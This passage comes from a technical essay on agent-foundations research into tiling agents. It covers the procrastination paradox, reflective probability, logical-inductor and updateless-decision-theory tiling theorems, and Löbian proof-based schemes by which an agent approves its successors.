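The button goal fails this test. A history in which the first press comes at step one million is identical, until that step, to a history with no press, yet the first has utility 1 and the second has utility 0. If an agent with a continuous utility function cares whether the button is pressed, it must also care when. If a press had the same utility at every step, the history with no press would have that utility too, because the utilities of histories with later and later presses must approach its utility.

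Suppose instead that pressing the button turns on a light, and the agent values each step at which the light is on. It gives the first step weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 1/2, so the first agent presses the button regardless of what it believes about the others.

With continuous utility, the oracle must also be right. In the button example, Bₙ may depend on an endless chain of other programs, so the conditions on the oracle do not determine Bₙ's value. A better program is possible if the utility is continuous, lies between 0 and 1, and can be computed to any precision from enough of the actions. The program draws a random number r between 0 and 1, then reads the agents' actions one at a time until it is clear whether the utility is above or below r. The range of possible utilities keeps shrinking, so the program stops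 with probability 1. It returns 1 if the utility is above r, which happens with probability equal to the expected utility, so the conditions on the oracle no longer allow a false value.

If each agent chooses the best action available, the agents also do as well as possible together. Suppose a different plan would do better. Since late actions matter little, changing only the first N actions would give most of the improvement. At least one of those N agents could then have done better by changing its own action while later agents acted as before, which contradicts the assumption that each agent chose the best action.

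For proof-based agents, Fallenstein and Soares use a similar restriction to extend trust. Let uₜ(a) be the expected utility at step t after action a, between 0 and 1, and let γₜ be the weight on that step, where all the weights have a finite sum. The agent wants to show that a is at least as good as the fallback b. That is equivalent to the following claim, for every N and M:

γ₀u₀(a) + ... + γ_N u_N(a) + (all weights after step N) ≥ γ₀u₀(b) + ... + γ_M u_M(b).

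The left side is what *a* earns up to step *N* plus the most it could still earn. If these quantities and the total of the weights are all rational and computable, each instance is a finite calculation. The whole claim then has the form for which each theory in Fallenstein's sound sequence trusts the next. The agents can approve successors without end. Because the theories are sound, if an agent proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing, then it is.

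### Deadlines, random choices and weaker reflection

If the line of agents is finite and they know where it ends, the last agent presses the button because it knows that nobody comes after it. Every earlier agent can foresee this and wait, so the button is pressed at the last moment. The same happens when each agent uses a weaker theory than its predecessor, because the last agent in that chain cannot prove its successor sound by this route and has to press.

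Some participants in discussions of the paradox doubted that it matters, since real agents probably do not have infinitely many successors. One reply was that people see at once, even in the infinite case, that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal system that does not yield this conclusion fails to capture part of how people reason about such situations, and one should be wary of relying on it in others. Having finitely many successors also helps only if the agents can use that fact. If they know only that there is a 1% risk at each step of the world ending before the next, waiting is worth at most 0.99 and they should press immediately. But if the risk shrinks fast enough, agents far along the line face almost none, and an agent that waits whenever it is 90% sure the button will be pressed later faces the original problem again.

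Another proposal makes agents choose at random, favouring an action more strongly the better it seems. Every agent then has some chance of pressing. If each has an independent chance of at least 1%, the chance that nobody has pressed after 500 steps is at most about 0.7%, and it goes to 0 as the line continues. The agents are then right to be certain that somebody will press. But this depends on their random mistakes, and agents that made fewer of them would take longer to press.

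Another suggestion for breaking Fallenstein's proof was to weaken the reflection principle, in the hope that an agent unable to establish that the probability of an eventual press exceeds 1 − ε would stop waiting. Suppose outer reflection guarantees only a probability of 0.99 instead of certainty. In line 1 of the argument for P, Later(n) then has a probability of at least 0.99 instead of 1. This still contradicts a probability below 0.9, so agents whose threshold for waiting is 0.9 still procrastinate. If the threshold is 0.999, the contradiction disappears, because every Later(n) could have a probability of 0.995 and every agent would press.

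This repair therefore requires agents to demand more certainty than their self-knowledge can provide. Even then, it only permits them to press. Every P that satisfies the original principle also satisfies the weaker one, so the weaker principle still allows the assignments under which nobody presses. Excluding those assignments would require a further condition.

### An endless future that matters as a whole

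Continuous utility is the most successful of these repairs, but it rules out some goals that people may have. One participant asked whether there is any number of steps t after which a wonderful civilisation could die and still be almost as good as one that lasts for ever. Anybody who answers no has a discontinuous utility function. Another participant defended such functions, arguing that a theory of rational preference should not exclude human preferences merely because they are awkward to compute.

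Critics replied that discontinuous utility causes trouble even without self-reference. There may be no best plan. If a press at step t is worth 1 − 1/(t + 2) and never pressing is worth 0, pressing later is always better, but never pressing is worst. It may also be impossible to compute how good a plan is. Suppose the world begins by choosing a random program, and the button is pressed at step n if that program halts at step n. A program can compute the probability of a press within the first million steps, but not the probability that the button is ever pressed, because that is the probability that a random program halts.

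The defender accepted that no foolproof test can detect when an agent will put something off for ever. He proposed judging the agent by what its human overseers think of its behaviour. If they say that an agent that keeps waiting should press the button now, it has made a mistake by their standard and can learn from it. His proposal gives up any guarantee about the outcome.

The civilisation example does not need so large a concession. Half of the continuity condition is enough to prevent procrastination: any history that falls short of the goal must do so irreversibly by some finite step. "Civilisation lasts for ever" meets this condition because if civilisation ends for good, it ends at a particular time. The goal is discontinuous, but it has the form "for every t", so Fallenstein's sound sequence can handle it if the environment is computable. An agent that uses P tends to be too pessimistic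 about such a goal rather than too confident.

The remaining problem is goals with no deadline, such as curing a disease some day. After any finite number of steps without a cure, one could still be found later. An agent can act well on such a goal if it also cares, even slightly, about how long people have to wait. If it doesn't care about this at all, none of its successors will ever have a new reason to stop waiting.

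## Have these ideas produced an agent that approves its successors?

Researchers have proved that several idealised agents approve their successors, but each proof assumes away part of the difficulty, and none of the agents relies on Christiano's P. One reason is that an agent needs more than trust in a successor's beliefs to approve it. The agent also has to compare the outcomes of building the successor and not building it. It will take only one of these actions and may give the other probability 0, but it still needs sensible beliefs about what would happen if it took the other.

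### Judging an action one will not take

A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a choice between action B, which yields 5, and action A, which yields 10 unless G is true, where G is equivalent to "P('G') < 0.1". A is worth 9, but an agent that is certain to choose B may still rate A below 5. This is because the agent evaluates A by dividing P('G and the agent chooses A') by P('the agent chooses A'), and both may be infinitesimal.

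The fixed-point proof confirms the commenter's guess that such a P exists. If we restrict the proof to assignments under which the agent has probability 0 of choosing A, any finite part of Ref(P) allows both terms of the ratio to have the same tiny positive value. A then looks worth 0, and the agent chooses B, as the restriction requires. If we restrict the proof to assignments with P(G) = 0.1 and probability 1 of choosing A, the ratio stays close to 0.1, so A looks worth about 9 and the agent chooses it. The agent therefore gets 5 under one reflective P and 9 under another, and both predict its choice correctly.

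Benja Fallenstein argued that the reflection principle is too weak here because it need not hold conditional on an action the agent does not take. He also considered an agent that "plays chicken" by taking any action it is certain not to take. One can then coherently imagine this agent choosing A, but only in a world where P('the agent chooses A') is 0, and the P in such a world assigns that world probability 0. Playing chicken would not exclude the bad P anyway, because the bad P gives 'the agent chooses A' an infinitesimal probability rather than 0.

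In the essay *coherent care*, Demski discusses other ways to handle actions of probability 0. If the agent never takes them, a decision problem can force an action on it by giving every other action probability 0. He prefers a "trembling hand", which gives every action at least a small probability. This works in the example if the tremble is independent of G. Suppose the agent prefers B but takes A by accident 1% of the time. P then gives "the agent chooses A" probability 0.01 and "G and the agent chooses A" probability 0.001. Outer reflection keeps the ratio of the two terms very close to 0.1, so the agent values A at about 9 and cannot prefer B. The drawback is that the agent sometimes takes an action it considers worse, which is dangerous if one option is to build an unsafe successor.

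Demski's *FixDT* (short for fixed-point decision theory), a November 2023 post that links back to the 2013 announcement, proposes that an agent make decisions by choosing among self-confirming beliefs. The agent adopts the state of belief with the highest expected utility among those that would be accurate if it held them. In the example, it would adopt the P under which it chooses A. However, no program can compute even one reflective P, let alone compare them all, so building an agent on this idea would require a less demanding kind of belief.

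### Logical inductors that keep their own choices

A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns changing probabilities to sentences and that no efficient trader can exploit without limit. A trader here is a strategy for betting on sentences, with the inductor's probabilities as the prices. In the long run the inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs: on the assumption that it will later give a sentence a probability above p, its present probability for that sentence is at least about p. Sam Eisenstat used this in 2018 to prove a tiling result about actions.

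His agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step. A computable, continuous utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to the whole infinite sequence of choices. The agent evaluates each option by the expected utility of the sequence made up of its actual past choices, that option, and then "whatever I will choose" for the rest of the future, and picks the option that scores higher. Late choices hardly affect a continuous utility, so all options would eventually look equally good and the result would be trivial. The proof therefore magnifies the differences at each step to compensate.

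Let B be a program whose choices are quick to compute in advance. The agent considers letting B choose for the next c steps, where c is a fixed number, before it takes over again. The theorem states that, in the long run, the agent expects no gain from this, even on the magnified scale. The argument goes as follows:

1. By assumption, the agent's expected utility for "whatever I choose" approaches its expected utility for the option it actually takes.
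2. By its rule for choosing, that option looks at least as good as B's. So the agent sees no gain in giving B one step.
3. Suppose B has already had k steps. The agent's present expectation matches its estimate of what it will expect at that point, because it trusts its later beliefs.
4. At that point, by lines 1 and 2, the agent will prefer its own choice to another one by B. So giving B a further step does not help either.

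The assumption in line 1 has to hold even for histories in which someone has changed the last c choices. It can fail in an environment that simulates the agent and gives a reward of 0 for the option the simulated agent chooses and 1 for the other. Each option then looks worth about 1/2, but the option the agent actually chooses is worth 0. If the environment keeps simulating the original agent after a rewrite, the agent has good reason to rewrite itself.

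The published account of the proof lists nine obstacles to a more general result. Several of them concern exactly what a builder would need:

- The agent compares itself only with programs whose choices it can work out beforehand. B may not consult the inductor's probabilities, and it can hardly even look at its surroundings if these are expensive to simulate. This avoids most of what the Vingean principle was meant to capture.
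- The number of steps c cannot grow. There are 2^c ways to change the last c choices, and the agent has to learn an approximate equality for each. If new ones keep arriving faster than it learns them, it may never trust itself over longer stretches. The account compares this to swimming to an island that keeps receding. A swimmer may be sure that steady swimming would get her there, yet stay ashore because she doubts that she would keep it up.
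- An agent that forgets its early choices may assume that it made them in its usual way. If B took over for a while, the later agent will no longer know this, so its judgement tells the present agent little about that case.
- The agent gets no feedback about actions it does not take, and a rewrite of its own code is a prime example.

The utility also depends only on the agent's choices, which leaves out anyone who predicts them. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a smaller visible sum alone. Eisenstat's agent would learn to take both sums, since recalculating the payoff with the prediction held fixed always favours this. Conditioning on choices would account for predictors but bring back the trouble with action A. Long sequences of choices that the agent would not make have tiny probabilities, and dividing by them magnifies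 small errors.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, also from 2018, describes the agent's situation in terms that still make sense after the agent rewrites its code. The utility function takes as input the agent's starting code and the code it might adopt, and the past and future choices are those the resulting chain of agents produces. The probabilities may come from a stage of a logical inductor but need not. The attempt did not become an accepted solution. In a later research plan, Demski cites only Eisenstat's result for agents based on logical induction, and calls it limited.

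### Is the Löbian approach still needed?

Demski has since lost interest in tiling through Löb's theorem. When a reader of the plan asked how central the Löbian obstacle was, he replied that probabilistic tiling results "seem like they can be strong enough", with solutions that look much less suspicious. He thinks it is a mistake to have an agent prove a safety condition for every action. He would rather prove safety properties of the whole system, show that they tile under reasonable assumptions, and check what happens when those assumptions are slightly false. He still expects arguments like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, though he hopes Payor's lemma can replace Löb's theorem there.

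James Payor, who found that lemma, still works on proof-based tiling. He accepts that realistic agents may have to settle for high probability, but asks what reason anyone has to trust a probability distribution on the safety questions that matter. The logical inductor is the best candidate he knows of for a trustworthy distribution, but its guarantees allow a finite amount of serious error. He suspects that anything that works with probabilities can also work in logic, once someone supplies the missing pieces.

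Payor's objection is strong against theorems about the long run, because an agent could build an unsafe successor while it is still making errors. The objection does not show that proofs do better, since an agent that acts on proofs also needs a reason to trust its axioms.

### The theorem of 2025

*Understanding Trust*, which later work cites as DHR25, contains three tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. Demski and colleagues chose updateless decision theory (UDT) for these agents because more familiar decision theories give agents reasons to change themselves.

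Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that updates on seeing heads refuses, because paying would now only lose it $10. Before the toss, however, committing to pay is worth $45 on average, so the same agent would have wanted to bind its later self. A UDT agent pays without needing to bind itself, because it keeps using its original probabilities and chooses the response to heads that it would have wanted to commit to.

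An agent using UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, chooses a single policy that specifies its response to every possible observation. If its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, it has no reason to modify itself, since some policy without self-modification produces the same behaviour. But this doesn't require the agent to trust a successor, because one calculation fixes all its responses in advance.

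UDT 1.0 considers each observation separately, so it has to rely on choices it has not yet worked out. This can go wrong even without self-modification. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red now. The second theorem excludes such traps by assuming, in effect, that the agent believes its own choices are good. Demski and colleagues call this assumption unjustifiable, and their third theorem replaces it with five others:

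- Limited self-modification: an action that modifies the agent fixes exactly one choice, at some other observation, and the choice it fixes is not itself a self-modification.
- Fairness: modifying itself is worth exactly as much to the agent as pretending to do so and then making the same later choice anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "whichever later choice belongs to the best pair of choices" as from the best pair when it is named explicitly.
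- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the later choice that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will choose by the rule of UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. For example, a robot running UDT 1.0 would never strictly prefer to rewire itself now so that it will turn left later.

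1. By fairness, rewiring is worth as much as pretending to rewire and later turning left.
2. That is one possible pair of choices, so it is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the robot expects at least as much if it makes a suitable choice now and later makes "whichever choice belongs to the best pair".
4. By action coordination, this is the same as "whichever choice then looks best".
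5. By knowledge of the decision procedure, that is what the robot will do anyway. So some action without rewiring is worth at least as much.

The argument depends mainly on line 3. Suppose the robot has worked out that turning left will be worth 10, but expects only 8 from "whatever I then judge best", because it may miscalculate. It would give up as much as 2 in value to commit to turning left now. Faith in joint argmax rules this out by requiring the robot to know the value of its later choice without knowing the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

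They also admit that the proof relies heavily on expectations about the agent's own expectations. They suggest making these rigorous with Christiano's framework, but note that it is not computationally feasible. Even a rigorous proof would not guarantee good choices, because the theorem shows only that an agent keeps its way of choosing, whether or not that way is good. In the example with actions A and B, an agent with the bad P thinks A is worth less than 5. By fairness, it gives the same low value to a modification that would make it choose A, so it has no reason to change and keeps choosing B.

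A computable version would replace the agent's fixed probabilities with those of a logical inductor. But an inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so it makes little sense for the agent to honour commitments based on them. Demski and colleagues want an agent that uses what it has learned unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a biased coin that the predictor tosses several times before the toss that counts. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and agree to pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them.

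UDT also has to consider every state of belief the agent might reach, but a sentence listing all the inductor's current probabilities is longer than any sentence to which it currently assigns a probability. In unpublished work, Eisenstat assigned probabilities to these long sentences so that each revision of the inductor's beliefs amounts to learning its next list of probabilities. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this, together with further coherence conditions, will support a tiling theorem, but they do not prove one.

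### Errors that vanish on average

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a 2026 note, relaxes the third theorem by letting faith in joint argmax fail by up to ε. The agent may then expect up to ε less from "whichever later choice belongs to the best pair" than from the best pair itself. The other steps of the proof are equalities or inequalities in the needed direction, so they don't increase the error. A self-modification can therefore look better than every alternative by at most ε.

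The note makes the error shrink by having the agent face the same two decisions repeatedly. The agent follows a design by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer in which hypotheses recommend actions and promise rewards. For each pair of choices the agent could make, one hypothesis recommends that pair and promises slightly less than the pair earns on average. This promise holds, so the agent must eventually expect at least the promised reward. The agent also must not keep overestimating its rewards. Its average reward therefore approaches that of the best pair, and the average error approaches 0.

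An average of 0 in the limit still allows infinitely many mistakes. If the agent errs in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on forever, it makes 100 errors in the first 10,000 rounds, which is only 1%. Such rare errors hardly matter for ordinary choices, but a single one could do lasting harm if the choice is a permanent change to the agent. The design still avoids making such changes just to learn their value, since by fairness the agent can learn it by pretending.

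For the assumptions of action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure, the note similarly replaces certainty with the agent's own probability that each assumption fails, and adds the resulting errors to ε. These errors also vanish on average if the agent's beliefs about the relevant comparisons are accurate in the long run and its estimates track actual rewards. The agent acts directly on its estimates, so it does not need beliefs about their accuracy, then beliefs about those beliefs, and so on.

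Even a perfect learner of this kind may choose badly if it treats one choice as evidence about the other. Suppose the agent first chooses X or Y, then L or R, with these rewards:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.1 |

X is better than Y whatever the second choice is. But if the agent believes that it would follow X with R and Y with L, X looks worth 0.2 and Y looks worth 0.8. The main theorem excludes this case by assuming that neither choice carries information about the other. The note gives two ways to avoid this assumption. One is to consider only situations in which the agent's actual first choice is best whatever the second choice is, though the best overall outcome may lie outside them. The other is to have the agent try every pair infinitely often, but less and less frequently, so that it learns from experience what each pair is worth, which doesn't help an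 agent that makes the decision only once.

The note proves less than its title suggests. Several of the proofs use the coherence conditions from *Understanding Trust*, which only conjectured that some version of them would be enough. The exploring agent also needs average rewards that never change. Most importantly for the Löbian obstacle, the result covers an agent that fixes one of its own later choices while using a single inductor. A separate successor would have its own inductor with its own probabilities, and the note leaves that case open.

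It suggests that in that case the builder should tell the successor which comparisons matter and what learning conditions it has to meet, rather than predict the successor's actions. The idea comes from Demski's follow-up work. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), he recalls that Scott Garrabrant proposed improving the theorems by letting UDT agents communicate. Demski's first proof sketch was wrong, and he discarded several drafts.

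### Approval by proof

Proof-based research has continued with a simpler model, which *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* introduced in 2017. Someone asks a program X whether it wants chocolate and whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X wins if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Otherwise it loses. X can find out whether any given sentence is provable in PA.

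X could accept only exact copies of itself, but then it would reject a successor whose code had been changed harmlessly. It could accept Y if PA proves that Y wins, but then it would reject itself because of the Löbian obstacle. It could also accept Y if PA proves "if X wins, then Y wins", but then it would accept every program, including those that refuse chocolate. If this conditional is provable, X accepts Y, and if X wins, every program it accepts wins too. PA can therefore prove that the conditional is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem PA proves the conditional.

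The solution is to count the steps it takes a program to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts chocolate, and it accepts a program Y if PA proves that, for every n, Y cannot lose within n steps if X cannot. X obviously accepts itself. It also wins if PA is sound. X cannot lose in one step, so the successors it accepts cannot either. X therefore cannot lose within two steps, and so on. The Löbian trick no longer works, because if X cannot lose within n steps, it follows only that its successors cannot lose within n − 1.

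Another solution, proposed by email, is for X to accept Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X would accept. Every later successor is then a program that X would accept. The two rules are not equivalent, since some programs satisfy the first but not the second.

In May 2025, Payor worked out another version. At first, a program counts as good if it and every program in any chain of accepted successors say yes to chocolate. A program that accepts Y when T proves that Y is good under this definition runs into the Löbian obstacle again, so Payor changes the definition. A program is good in the new sense if it says yes to chocolate and T proves that each successor it accepts is good in the new sense. Suppose a program says yes to chocolate and accepts exactly those successors that T proves are good in the new sense. To show that this program is good, one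 only has to show that T proves its accepted successors good, which holds because the program selects them that way. So it accepts itself, as well as every successor that the old program would have accepted.

One reader worried that several properties might fit this circular definition, so that agents using different ones would not trust each other. He withdrew the objection because, by Löb's theorem, all such properties are provably equivalent.

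The new definition only postpones the need for soundness. To conclude that a whole chain of successors will say yes to chocolate, one has to infer at each generation that what T proves is true. Suppose T is PA together with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". T then proves that T proves everything, including that every program is good in the new sense. Payor's program would therefore accept a successor that says yes to chocolate but accepts programs that refuse chocolate. Weaver's box rule fails for the same theory.

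Payor notes that someone proposed the idea behind his solution 13 years earlier, and he calls the solution brittle. For example, his program does not accept a successor that selects its own successors by looking for a proof that a proof of their goodness exists. He would prefer a logic that kept track of the lengths of proofs, because he thinks Löb's theorem causes trouble when a proof of fixed length has to show that proofs of any length can be trusted.

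A reader asked whether probabilities could relax the condition. Each agent would have to prove only that its successor is very likely to say yes to chocolate, with a chance of failure that shrinks each generation. If the chance is 1% for the first successor and halves each time, the chance that any successor fails is at most 2%. Payor agreed that a more realistic agent might use such a condition, provided it had a probability distribution it could trust.
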